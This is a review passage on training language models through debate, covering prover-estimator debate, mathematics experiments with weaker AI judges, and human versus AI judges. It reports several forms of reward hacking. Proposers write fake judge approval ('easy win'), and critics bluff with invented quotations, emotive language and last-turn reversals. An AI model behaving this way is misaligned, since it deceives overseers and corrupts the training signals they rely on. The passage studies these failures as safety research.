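Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed the rewards partly to make such signals less rare. With three rounds of ten subclaims each, a critic that challenges subclaims at random would find a single flaw in only one of every 1,000 debates. In their protocol, the number of debates needed for a useful signal grows in proportion to ρ<sup>*d*</sup>, which is 64 in this case. They also recommend updating the estimator several times for each update to the proposer, so that the proposer trains against an estimator close to its best response.

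### An attempt to train the debaters

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried this with language models. They trained one copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small open model, as the proposer and another as the estimator. The questions came from QuALITY, a multiple-choice reading test with passages that often run to several thousand words. The proposer defended an answer by splitting it into subclaims, and the estimator gave each a probability. More capable models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, judged by majority vote over several checks.

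Training lasted up to 100 iterations, with three debates per question in each. The estimator learned in every iteration and the proposer in every fifth, so the proposer received at most 20 updates. For each subclaim, the estimator's reward was

−(truth − estimate)²

The estimator therefore lost 0.04 for an estimate of 0.8 if the subclaim was true and 0.64 if it was false. The proposer's reward encouraged it to find subclaims the estimator had misjudged and to make arguments that led to correct final answers.

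Guan and Hou report that the debates consistently failed to produce truthful or robust reasoning. The models either learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settled into play that conveyed no useful information. They conclude that gradient-based training may not be able to learn an equilibrium that is good in theory, and they argue that the models' small size does not fully explain the failure.

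Their experiment is a good reason not to assume that the theorem carries over to real training, but it is much weaker evidence about whether capable debaters could reach the honest equilibrium. The theorem assumes a proposer that can answer every subclaim and knows a stable way to divide up the problem. A model with a billion parameters may be unable to do either with a long reading passage. In a comparison that involved no training and used 300 held-out questions, a few apparently perfect scores came from estimators that had failed even to produce a valid probability.

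Guan and Hou meant the majority vote at the end of each debate to reflect the stability requirement. But stability concerns how errors in the subclaims affect the conclusion, and voting doesn't change that. The rewards also differed from the theory. They weren't zero-sum, because the estimator learned from the judge's labels for individual subclaims and the proposer earned some reward for correct final answers.

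The original rewards would have let the researchers check their progress, which the equal win rates of symmetric debate don't allow. In prover-estimator debate, an honest proposer with a suitable argument can earn at least 1/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup> on average, while a less accurate one should earn measurably less. A developer could use that difference only if the estimator is close to its best response, because a proposer can also earn a high reward by lying to a weak estimator.

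## What proposers and critics learn from a judge with systematic errors

Guan and Hou's proposer and estimator were copies of a model with a billion parameters. Two other experiments from 2026 trained much larger models under simpler rules, in which a proposer solves a mathematics problem, a critic attacks the solution, and a weaker model decides who wins. In both, the proposers became more accurate, while the critics learned to make exaggerated or false objections.

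### What a proposer learns without a critic

Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and used the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong secondary-school students. The researchers trained the model on half the problems and measured its progress on the other half. The judge could solve about 67% of the held-out problems by itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it. This fit the researchers' aim of imitating a future in which an older AI system supervises a newer one.

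When the proposer trained alone, its accuracy rose to a peak and then fell, while its reward kept rising. It had learned to write parts of its solution in the voice of the judge or an imaginary critic, agreeing that the argument was sound. About 90% of its solutions did this by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The proposer also adopted an authoritative tone, relied on shortcuts and sometimes declared that the problem was flawed.

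In one problem, a boss adds nine numbered letters to a secretary's pile over the course of a day, and the secretary types whichever letter is on top when there is time. At lunch the secretary mentions that letter 8 is done. The question is how many typing orders are possible for whatever remains. The proposer assumed that letter 9 would always come first after lunch, which left only the question of which of the first seven letters remained, and answered 2<sup>7</sup> = 128. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive after the secretary has typed some of the leftover letters. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, there are *k* + 2 possibilities for letter 9, so the correct answer is

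sum over *k* from 0 to 7 of [ C(7, *k*) × (*k* + 2) ] = 704

where C(7, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* letters from seven. After its calculation, the proposer added that the critic could find no flaws, that the judge would find each step easy to follow, and that this was an "easy win". The judge repeated the proposer's reasoning and accepted the answer.

The judge's weights did not change during the run, but its written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar outcome in a study where the judge wrongly favoured phrases that usually introduce reasoning. By the end, 94% of the model's outputs were just the words "Thought Process:".

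Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge's accuracy with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

(*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √[(*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)]

The judge accepts *TP* right answers and *FP* wrong ones, and rejects *TN* wrong answers and *FN* right ones. The coefficient is 1 if every verdict is correct and 0 if the verdicts are uncorrelated with the truth.

The Matthews correlation coefficient between the judge's verdicts and the truth shows more clearly than accuracy that a judge has been hacked. Suppose 75 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 72 of these and 15 of the 25 wrong ones. The judge is correct 82% of the time, and the coefficient is 0.46. If the proposer then learns to make the judge accept every right answer and 24 of the 25 wrong ones, the judge is still correct 76% of the time, but the coefficient drops to 0.17. In the single-player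 runs, the coefficient fell steadily.

### What changed when the critic joined in

With a critic in the game, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer. The proposer's accuracy peaked slightly higher and then levelled off near that peak instead of falling.

| Source of the proposer's reward | Peak proposer accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, after reading a critique | 74.7% |
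| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts alone and training on the true answers:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

Two percentage points is a small gain, and the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they warn that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. They also combined four debate runs with different word limits or prompts and compared them with three single-player runs. The figure for the answer key comes from a single run.

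Kenton and colleagues think it matters more that accuracy lasted. They could find the single-player peak only because they had an answer key. A developer without one could easily train past the peak while the reward still looked good. Stopping late did much less harm with debate.

The researchers don't know exactly why debate raised the peak. Their best guess is that an accurate judge lets the proposer keep learning mathematics longer before persuasion becomes the easier way to gain reward. This would fit the view that debate works by keeping verdicts accurate.

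They also tried to protect the judge without adding a critic. In one attempt, the judge chose between two solutions. In another, the proposer had to write short numbered steps that the judge could check one at a time. Both did worse than ordinary single-player training. The judge's comparisons were especially easy to exploit because its preferences often depended on something other than correctness.

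### A judge that rejected more and more correct answers

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a similar experiment in which the judge got worse during debate training. In that experiment, Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, played both proposer and critic on the harder problems in MATH, a standard collection of competition questions. The main judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller and weaker model. In the longer of two versions, the proposer gave a solution, the critic attacked it, the proposer replied, and the critic had the last word. The shorter version ended after the first critique.

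| | Kenton and colleagues | Qwen experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Model in training | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B, or Qwen3-30B-A3B itself |
| Limit on critiques | 50, 100 or 150 words | 768 tokens (several hundred words) |
| Debate runs | Four in the main comparison | One random seed |
| Proposer accuracy | Rose, then levelled off | Rose throughout |
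| Judge accuracy | Held up for much longer than without a critic | Fell, sharply in the longer version with the Llama judge |

With the Llama judge, both versions of debate made the proposer more accurate than single-player training did, though less accurate than training on the true answers. But after about 50 training steps of the longer version, the judge's accuracy dropped sharply, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, calling complete work incomplete or saying it failed as a proof. In the longer version, the critic first agreed that the solution seemed correct, then declared it wrong in its final speech, when the proposer could no longer reply.

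The proposer's accuracy kept rising even when the judge was likely to reject a correct solution.

The researchers also tried Qwen itself as the judge. False rejections then increased more slowly, but debate no longer had a clear advantage over single-player training. This judge was almost perfect at the start, so a critic had little to add. This matches the finding in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that a critic is useful only if it can tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge can.

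A single random seed is weak evidence for ranking the methods. The researchers also put more work into the prompts for debate than into those for single-player training, and they didn't test how much of the result depended on a note in the debaters' prompts about seeking the truth. The growing rejection of correct answers is more credible because it happened with both judges and the transcripts show how the critic caused it.

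Kenton and colleagues point out that the Qwen model could already solve most of the problems before training. They suspect the researchers limited the length of its reasoning for this reason, to leave it room to improve. Part of the rise in accuracy may therefore have come from the model learning to fit its solutions within that limit.

### Learning from verdicts that are mostly wrong

A proposer can learn from a judge that rejects most of its correct work, as long as the judge rejects wrong answers even more often. Suppose the judge accepts 20% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, and half of the attempts at a question are right. The average reward is 12.5%, so the average advantages are

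right answers: 20% − 12.5% = +7.5 points

wrong answers: 5% − 12.5% = −7.5 points

Training makes right answers more likely even though four out of five of them lose, because the signal comes from the difference between the judge's acceptance rates for right and wrong answers. A lenient judge who accepts 95% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones would produce the same advantages.

Training can still push toward right answers when the judge is wrong most of the time. If 90% of attempts are right and the acceptance rates stay the same, the judge gives the wrong verdict in 72.5% of debates. The average reward is then 18.5%, so right answers have an advantage of +1.5 points and wrong answers −13.5.

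In this example, the judge treats right and wrong answers just as it did before, and its accuracy falls from 57.5% to 27.5% only because the proposer has improved. A developer therefore can't conclude from a drop in judge accuracy alone that the proposer is learning the wrong thing. In the Qwen experiment, however, the judge became harsher towards correct answers, so the proposer's improvement can't explain the whole drop.

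Learning from so few acceptances is slow. If a model makes eight attempts at a question, four of them right, and the judge gives one verdict on each, the judge has about a one-in-three chance of rejecting all eight. The model then learns nothing from that question, because all eight attempts get the same reward. Averaging several votes on each attempt, as Kenton and colleagues did, makes such ties less common. Many training algorithms also divide the advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards, as Gupta and Joshi explain. In the first example, this would roughly triple the 7.5-point advantages, but it would magnify the random variation just as much.

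False rejections may also do less damage than false acceptances. *Rate or Fate?* finds that when the gap between how often a judge accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones is held fixed, accepting many wrong answers often harms training more than rejecting many right ones. Gupta and Joshi give figures from programming experiments in which this gap was 30 points. The model scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 when there were no errors. The experimenters introduced these errors at random, though, and a critic's errors are not random.

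The averages of 20% and 5% could also hide an exploitable mistake, like the one line that always persuaded the judge in the earlier example. Rescaling the rewards to cancel the judge's average errors would not fix this. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* notes that its correction assumes the errors don't depend on what the model writes, and that misleading phrases can break this assumption.

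So the proposer can learn even from an unfair critic, as long as the critic's attacks succeed more often against wrong answers than right ones. In the example, they succeed 95% of the time against wrong answers and 80% against right ones.

### Why the same judge taught critics to bluff

All of the proposer's attempts at a question face similarly harsh critics, so the harshness mostly cancels out of the advantages. The remaining differences reflect how well each solution withstands criticism, and correct solutions usually withstand it better.

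Harshness doesn't cancel out for the critic. In Kenton and colleagues' procedure, the critic's critiques of a solution compete with each other, and if the solution is right, the most misleading critique gets the highest reward. At the peak of debate training, about three in four of the proposer's answers to held-out problems were right, so on most problems the critic could win votes only by misleading the judge. As the proposer improves, honest criticism wins votes on fewer problems.

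The Qwen experiment compared critics across eight debates about the same problem, each with its own solution. A critique could therefore earn a positive advantage just because it faced a wrong solution. Training would reinforce everything the critic had written, including any bluster around the real objection.

Early in training, Kenton and colleagues' critic often conceded that a solution was correct. By late in training it rarely did. It had settled on two main strategies:

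- It pointed out steps that the proposer really had skipped or failed to justify. The judge found these objections convincing.
- It quibbled about the wording of the problem, for example by asking whether the numbers had to be real or could be complex. This sometimes won a few of the judge's eight votes, but seldom a majority.

This happened even with the "Honest Broker" prompt, because the reward for winning was the same whatever the prompt said.

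Two of the debates that Kenton and colleagues publish show a good objection and a bad one. In one, the proposer had to find the smallest value of an expression involving three positive numbers. It calculated the value at a boundary that no three positive numbers can reach. The critic explained this in fewer than 100 words. The judge checked the point and correctly ruled against the proposer, although it never found the true minimum.

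In the other debate, the proposer had correctly solved a problem about logarithms and dealt separately with a special case. The critic claimed that the proposer's treatment of this case contradicted its own method. The judge reworked the algebra, confirmed both of the proposer's answers and rejected the objection. The researchers picked these debates as illustrations, so the examples don't show how often the judge could tell the difference.

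In a post about the paper, Kenton and colleagues say that they mostly don't mind what the critic does, as long as the proposer ends up correct and aligned. They plan to use only the proposer's first answer after training and discard the rest of the debate. They accept that the critic may lie, and compare it to a defence attorney, who makes the best possible case whether or not the client is guilty. Their critics didn't quite live up to this ideal, because besides pointing out real mistakes, they used bold type and capital letters and demanded that the judge rule against a supposedly catastrophic, irrefutable flaw.

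This defence is reasonable if honesty means only that the proposer's answers are correct, but it doesn't make the debate itself honest. Someone who read the transcripts to decide whether to trust an answer would have to discount much of what the critic said.

In the Qwen experiment, the researchers attributed the critic's behaviour to a flaw in the rules of the game, which gave the critic no reward for honesty and always let it speak last. They suggested penalising the critic when the proposer shows that an objection is spurious, or having both debaters give their final statements at the same time. They weren't sure these changes would make the rules robust, because each fix might reveal a subtler problem.

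They had also tried letting both debaters offer a solution. This is closer to the game Irving and colleagues first proposed, and it doesn't force anyone to attack a correct answer. The two solutions were often essentially the same. The debaters then either agreed or argued over details that didn't matter, so the judge had little to decide.

### Limits on the length of critiques

Kenton and colleagues' success depended on limiting the length of critiques. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour longer text. The proposer's accuracy collapsed. One likely reason is that a proposer that loses nearly every debate gets nearly the same reward for every attempt, so it can't learn which attempts were better.

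The researchers therefore told the critic to stay within 50, 100 or 150 words and penalized it for every word over the limit. The critic's private reasoning had no length limit. All three word limits led to similar peak accuracy. At 150 words the critic was more aggressive and occasionally dominated the game, but the proposer's accuracy remained stable.

The judge's prompts already included instructions to ignore persuasive language and to remember that the critic would look for flaws even in correct solutions, but these evidently weren't enough. Allowing draws didn't help either; in preliminary runs, the results were no better than with single-player training.

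A word limit weakens honest critics as well as dishonest ones. Some mistakes take more than 150 words to explain, especially when the judge has trouble following the solution, so subtle errors may go undetected. The limit also addresses only one of the judge's biases. Kenton and colleagues would prefer rules, or stronger judges, that allow longer arguments without giving the critic an easy way to win.

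The researchers could see accuracy collapse because they had an answer key. On a task without one, a developer might notice that the critic was winning nearly every debate, but would have to work out whether the proposer was getting worse or the critic was fooling the judge.

### An extra turn for a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues expected debate to matter more when the judge couldn't solve the problems alone. To test this, they turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its written evaluation to fewer than 50 words. They compared single-player training, the usual debate, and a longer debate in which the proposer could answer the critique.

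The longer debate kept the judge's verdicts most accurate, followed by the usual debate and then single-player training. The proposer's accuracy had the same ranking. The extra turn nearly made up for the judge's weakness, but it had made no difference in preliminary runs with the normal judge, whose accuracy was not falling anyway.

The debaters did not argue more honestly in front of the weaker judge. In the shorter debates, the critic mostly bluffed by inventing quotations from the proposer's solution or falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the problem, and the judge was easy to sway. The real mistakes the critic found were nearly all copying errors. In the longer debates, the critic behaved much the same, and the proposer responded with bold type, capital letters and accusations of its own.

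Even so, the proposer's answer seemed to bring the judge's attention back to the mathematics. This makes some sense, because a proposer can refute an invented quotation by pointing to what it wrote, but has no equally good reply when the mistake is real. A rebuttal could therefore reduce the success of false objections more than that of true ones, and the proposer learns from that difference.

In one published example, the proposer correctly solved a problem about two numbers for which *x<sup>y</sup>* = *y<sup>x</sup>*. The critic named no error and only urged the judge to look carefully at one of the derivatives. The proposer replied that the derivative was standard and explained what it was for. The judge dismissed the critique. Kenton and colleagues call the overall result a tentative point in favour of longer debates, but say the behaviour in the later turns was not what they had hoped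 for.

### Rewarding the critic for the truth

An obvious way to stop a critic from bluffing is to reward it for leading the judge to the correct verdict. Kenton and colleagues tried this after noticing that the critic's reward in their main runs levelled off early. As described earlier, the critic learned to recognise wrong solutions but was slow to learn to convince the judge of the truth.

Part of the difficulty may be that the judge had to rule only on whether the final answer was correct. A critic can show that one step is wrong, but a solution with a bad step may still end in the right answer. To be certain of the answer, the judge would have to solve the problem itself, which is much harder than checking a single step. This removes some of debate's intended advantage, since the theory relies on the judge having to settle only a small, easy question at the end.

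The truth-rewarded critic also had a broader task than an ordinary critic, because it had to defend right answers as well as attack wrong ones. It therefore couldn't rely on a single style of argument, whereas an ordinary critic can use the same harsh tone on every solution. Kenton and colleagues left the cause for future work.

Even if the critic had learned quickly, the method would be hard to use in practice. It needs an answer key, and a developer who had one could train the proposer on it directly.

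### People and AI models as judges

Both training experiments used AI judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested whether people respond to debates differently from AI judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known facts from science and technology, one defending the true claim and the other the false one. Each had three turns of up to 100 words. The judges chose a claim before and after reading the debate. The human judges had no expertise in the topics, and the researchers recruited roughly equal numbers of people with correct and incorrect general beliefs about a topic.

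After reading a debate, people chose the true claim 57.6% of the time, up from 41.3%. When a single AI argued for one of the claims and answered their questions, their accuracy hardly changed. The table compares the human result with those of AI judges that started with no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate | Statistically significant change? |
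|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41% | 58% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72% | 48% | Yes |

Two other small open models also became less accurate on average, though not significantly. One was Llama 3.1 8B, the judge that trained critics easily misled in the Qwen experiment. It seems to have been a poor judge of debates even when nobody had trained the debaters against it.

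The researchers also told some AI judges to hold a false belief about the topic. Debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. These results are hard to interpret because the researchers used the same prompt to ask the judge to answer from the assigned perspective and to change its mind if the arguments were strong enough.

Combining judges helped people more than it helped AI models. When the researchers pooled people's answers and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Voting did not significantly improve any panel of AI judges instructed to hold certain beliefs, whether it had three members or seven. Discussion helped only when a panel of seven included different models. When all the judges were copies of one model, those in the minority gave up correct views more often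 than mistaken ones.

The study suggests that people can learn from a debate, but it doesn't show that they would be better than AI judges for training debaters. After the debates, they were still less accurate than most of the AI judges, which probably knew many of the facts already and so had less to gain. More importantly, nobody trained the debaters against the human judges. The Qwen critic took dozens of training steps to learn how much harsh language could sway its judge, and debaters trained as long against people might find comparable weaknesses.

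People may also be too slow to judge most training debates. Kenton and colleagues note that one attempt at a long task can be millions of tokens long, far more than anyone could read in time to provide a reward. They expect AI to judge the debates, while people write the rules and audit the results.

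## Whether a learning opponent teaches more than a fixed critic

In both mathematics experiments the critic learned alongside the proposer, so the main results don't show whether the critic needs to learn. A fixed critic, which follows a prompt but never trains, would use less compute and couldn't learn to bluff. If a proposer learned as much from a fixed critic, debate would need an opponent but not self-play. We would expect this if debate only improves the verdicts.

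### What self-play could add

A learning critic can improve as the proposer does. Suppose half of a proposer's attempts at a question are right, and a fixed critic misses most of the subtle errors in the rest. Right answers win 95% of the time and wrong ones 90%, so their average advantages are only +2.5 and −2.5 points. If a critic learns to find the subtle errors, right answers might win 90% of the time and wrong ones 50%. The advantages are then +20 and −20 points, so the proposer learns much faster from the same mixture of answers.

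The verdict on a particular answer can also change, as in the earlier case of a proof with a gap. If such proofs win 80% of the time when the average is 60%, training makes them more common. Once the critic has learned to point out the gap, they might win only 30% of the time, and training makes them rarer again. With a fixed critic and a frozen judge, they would keep winning 80% of the time throughout training, because the critic and judge together act as a single judge that never changes. In their post about the paper, Kenton and colleagues hypothesise that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find its flaws unless developers take steps to prevent this.

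But changes in the verdicts aren't always improvements. The critic that won nearly every debate by writing at length also changed them, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed.

When one model plays both roles, practice at criticism could improve its answers, for example by teaching it to check its own steps. Kenton and colleagues mention SPIRAL, a system in which language models got better at reasoning by playing zero-sum games against themselves, so practice at one task can improve another. But they also warn that learning one role may interfere with learning the other. Using separate models would avoid this but would need twice the memory for weights.

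### Choosing the best of many debates

The selection experiment by Arcadia Alignment, mentioned earlier, also tested whether a stronger critic helps, again without training any models. It worked as follows:

1. The debater model writes 50 solutions to a question and 50 critiques of each solution.
2. A judge reads each solution with one critique and answers "yes" or "no" to whether the solution is correct. The solution's score is the probability the judge gave to "yes", as a share of the total for both words.
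3. To imitate a better critic, the researchers draw *m* critiques of each solution at random and keep the one that gives the solution its lowest score. They calculate the average result of doing this, which becomes the solution's value.
4. To imitate a better proposer, they draw *n* solutions and keep the one with the highest value.
5. An answer key shows how often the chosen solution is right.

With *m* = 1 the critic is as good as its prompt makes it, and a larger *m* imitates a critic that has learned to win. The researchers didn't need to repeat the draws, because a formula gives the chance of choosing each solution. If *N* solutions are ranked from worst (1) to best (*N*), the chance of choosing the one with rank *r* is

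(*r* / *N*)<sup>*n*</sup> − ((*r* − 1) / *N*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With 50 solutions and ten draws, the top solution has an 18% chance, up from 2% with one draw.

An invented example with one right solution, one wrong solution and three critiques of each shows how a stronger critic could help.

| | Scores after each critique | Value with *m* = 1 | Value with *m* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right solution** | 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
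| **Wrong solution** | 0.95, 0.90, 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

The wrong solution looks better than the right one when each faces an average critique. But one critique of the wrong solution is very damaging, and a critic that chooses the better of two critiques uses it often enough to put the right solution ahead. If the very damaging critique were instead a false objection to the right solution, a stronger critic would do harm.

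The debaters in the main experiments were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the judge was a smaller open model, Qwen3.6-35B. The 28 questions were programming problems, ARC puzzles and proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. The researchers picked questions that Sonnet usually got wrong, to leave room for improvement.

Adding a critic generally made the chosen solutions more accurate. Letting the proposer reply raised accuracy further on the programming problems and puzzles but lowered it on the Lean proofs. However, strengthening the critic from *m* = 1 to *m* = 10 or strengthening the replies made almost no difference on any of the three tasks. The pattern was similar with other debaters and judges, and on 30 questions chosen at random from those Sonnet sometimes solved.

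Another experiment tested whether debate helped only because it used more text. The proposer could think for as long as the longest debate, with no critic. Debate still did better on the programming problems and puzzles, but the extra thinking helped more on the Lean proofs.

### Where a stronger critic did help

The average combines some very different results across questions. On five of the ten programming problems, a stronger critic made the proposer more accurate because the critic was better at working out an input that would make a faulty program fail.

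One of these problems involves a random walk on a tree with *N* arms, each *M* steps long. The walker starts at the centre and paints every point it reaches, and the program must calculate the average number of steps until every point is painted. The proposer had guessed the formula *N* × *M* × (*N* × *M* + *N* − 1) because it matched a single sample case. In one critique, the critic tried some small cases and concluded that the formula happened to be right for them. The judge still gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. In a stronger critique, the critic considered two arms of length one, where the formula gives 6, and claimed that the answer should be 4. The judge's estimate fell to zero.

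The formula does fail in that case, so the winning critique led the judge to the correct verdict, but the number it gave was wrong. The true answer is 5, because the walker takes one step to the first end and one step back, then needs three more on average to reach the other end.

On another problem, strengthening the critic made the proposer less accurate. Even in its most damaging critique, the critic couldn't find an input on which the faulty program failed, so choosing that critique didn't reveal the mistake.

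### Why the experiment could have missed an effect

Arcadia Alignment's researchers don't claim to have shown that training a critic is useless. They give three reasons why their method might miss a small benefit:

- When the proposer chooses among only a few solutions, even a perfect critic can't help much. If 30% of solutions are right, a proposer that chooses between two can be right at most 51% of the time.
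- When the critic chooses among only a few critiques, it has little effect on how the solutions rank.
- When the critic chooses among many, its effect could be larger, but so is the random error. With ten draws from 50 critiques, the five strongest carry about 65% of the weight, so the result depends heavily on those five.

On the programming problems with replies, a stronger critic seemed to help slightly once the proposer was choosing among many solutions, but the uncertainty was too large to tell whether the effect was real.

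The researchers also suspect that they didn't put the proposer under enough pressure. A learning critic should matter most after the proposer has found ways to beat the fixed one. In some of their results, accuracy with a critic was only beginning to fall as the pressure increased.

Other features of the method may have favoured the fixed critic. With *m* = 1, a solution's value is its average score over all 50 critiques. A follow-up comment on the post tested the two uses of extra critiques separately and found that averaging over them had a large effect, while picking the most damaging ones had very little, except on programming problems with replies. In Kenton and colleagues' training procedure, each sampled solution faces only one critique, so its reward is much noisier.

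The prompt also forbade the critic to concede, whereas Kenton and colleagues' critic had to learn not to concede during training. A better prompt may therefore provide some of what a critic gains from training. But the Arcadia debaters had no private reasoning, which could have weakened even the best critiques. A critic would sometimes list several supposed flaws, withdraw them, and then find a real one that the judge no longer trusted.

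The most important limitation is that the experiment didn't change any weights, so it couldn't test whether practice at criticism improves a model's answers. It also chose the best solution to each question separately, so it couldn't show a proposer learning a trick on one question and using it on thousands of others. Kenton and colleagues have some evidence that judge-hacking tricks do spread this way. The gap between a model's rewards on training problems and on new ones was smaller when it trained on a judge's verdicts than when it trained on an answer key. They take this to mean that learning to convince a judge generalises more easily than learning mathematics. If so, a learning critic would be most useful against exploits that spread across questions, which this method is least able to produce.

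### Fixed critics in training

The main evidence that a learning opponent teaches more than a fixed critic comes from preliminary runs in which Kenton and colleagues trained a proposer against frozen critics accessed through an API. The results were similar to or worse than those of single-player training. Kenton and colleagues conclude that it is essential to train the critic together with the proposer.

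That conclusion is stronger than their evidence, which is a single sentence without figures or learning curves. A fixed critic could fail for reasons other than being fixed. It might concede too readily, or it might know no more than the judge, in which case *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* would predict little benefit even at the start. The debates might also have been poorly balanced, since the researchers needed several attempts to get good results even from a critic that learned.

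The failure is still surprising, because an untrained critic was enough to improve accuracy in the Arcadia results. Perhaps a fixed critic helps at first and the proposer then learns to get around it. Only a record of the proposer's accuracy throughout such a run would show whether this happened.

### Matches between earlier and later checkpoints

If a learning critic matters, it should get better at opposing the proposer during training. The win rate in self-play can't show this, because it may stay level while both sides improve. Kenton and colleagues therefore saved copies of the model as it trained, called checkpoints, and had proposers debate critics saved earlier or later by 5% of the run's length.

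Later proposers won more often than earlier ones against the same critic until about 40% of the way through training. Later critics won more often than earlier ones against the same proposer until about 25%. After those points, neither side improved consistently. The proposer's accuracy on held-out problems also levelled off at around 40%.

The researchers saw no clear sign of cycling, in which players keep changing without getting better. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always counters the opponent's last move goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Debaters could also cycle if a critic stopped raising an old objection, the proposer went back to the mistake that objection had exposed, and the critic had to learn the objection again.

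Matches between neighbouring checkpoints can't completely rule out cycling. A player moving slowly around a cycle would beat its recent opponents at every stage, which would look like steady progress. Cycling is unlikely for the proposer, because its accuracy against the answer key rose during the first 40% of training. There is no equivalent check for the critic, whose later versions may only have been better at swaying the judge. Matches between checkpoints from opposite ends of the run would be a better test.

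If the critic stopped improving a quarter of the way through the run, a copy frozen at that point might have served just as well for the rest of it. Neither the Arcadia experiment nor the runs with frozen API critics tested a critic that was trained and then frozen. However, the critic might still have been adapting to the proposer's new habits without getting stronger overall.

### Earlier experiments with assigned sides

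Two earlier projects trained debaters to defend answers the experimenters assigned. In both, the debaters argued about a question with two possible answers. They could read the whole story, while the judge saw only the passages they quoted.

In a 2023 progress update from Anthropic, Radhakrishnan reported training versions of Claude 2 as debaters with reinforcement learning. The two debaters competed without seeing each other's arguments, and their reward depended on how strongly the judge preferred one answer to the other. Debaters from later in training beat earlier ones, but the judge was not clearly more accurate when the debaters were stronger. The judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% during one run, but the researchers were also training the judge on correct answers in that run, so the increase can't be credited to the debaters alone. When one debater was stronger than the other,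 the judge's accuracy depended heavily on which one defended the correct answer.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) obtained a clearer result in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate debates by people and by GPT-4. The model then debated itself, writing two versions of each speech, and training made it more likely to produce the version that rated better based on a judge's confidence at the end of the debate. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, which they had trained on human verdicts and then kept fixed.

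After two rounds, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate than when it judged debates by the model before this training. The researchers also trained models to persuade the judge without an opponent. The judge accepted their answers about 50% of the time, up from 36%, but was no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The two kinds of training led to different styles of argument. Trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as they had before training. Models that trained alone appeared to quote less, and 98% of what they quoted in their second speeches was repeated from their first. The debaters' skills also carried over better to GPT-4o, a judge they had never trained with. The correlation between a model's success with the training judge and its success with GPT-4o was 0.98 for debaters and 0.51 for models that trained alone. Models that trained with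 an opponent seem to have learned arguments that persuade judges more generally, and fewer tricks that work on only one judge.

Arnesen and colleagues also tried to find out which part of the debate helped the judge. The table shows the judge's accuracy, averaged over models from different stages of training.

| What the judge reads | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| One model's case for one answer | 68% |
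| A case for each answer, judged separately and then combined | 72% |
| Both cases together, by models that never saw each other's speeches | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Seeing both sides accounts for seven of the nine points between the top and bottom rows. The other two could come from the debaters' replies or from training with an opponent. The researchers found little sign that replies mattered, since judges were equally accurate after one-turn debates. They suggest that training with an opponent may have discouraged the debaters from exploiting the judge.

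This is good evidence for having an opponent, but much weaker evidence on whether the opponent has to learn. The researchers never trained a debater against an opponent that stayed the same throughout. Their opponent changed only between the two rounds, when they used the newly trained model to generate more debates.

The two projects also couldn't measure whether debate makes a model's own answers more accurate, because the debaters didn't choose which answer to defend. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael described this as a gap in the research. The experiments had improved the supervisor's accuracy, but the aim is to improve the trained model's.

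### Fixed and learning critics outside debate

*RLAC* (2025) compares a learning critic with a fixed one more directly, using real weight updates but no debate. One model writes a program, and a critic proposes a test that the program might fail. The programs reached a success rate of 92.1% against a fixed critic and 93.3% when the critic learned too. The fixed critic's tests became minor variations on earlier ones, and the model learned to avoid them by simplifying its programs instead of fixing the bugs.

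An opponent that keeps improving should prevent this, although the gain was only 1.2 points. The gain may not carry over to debate, where the critic only has to convince a judge. In *RLAC*, an external validator checks the critic's objections, so the critic can't succeed by bluffing, and learning pushes it towards tests that expose real faults.

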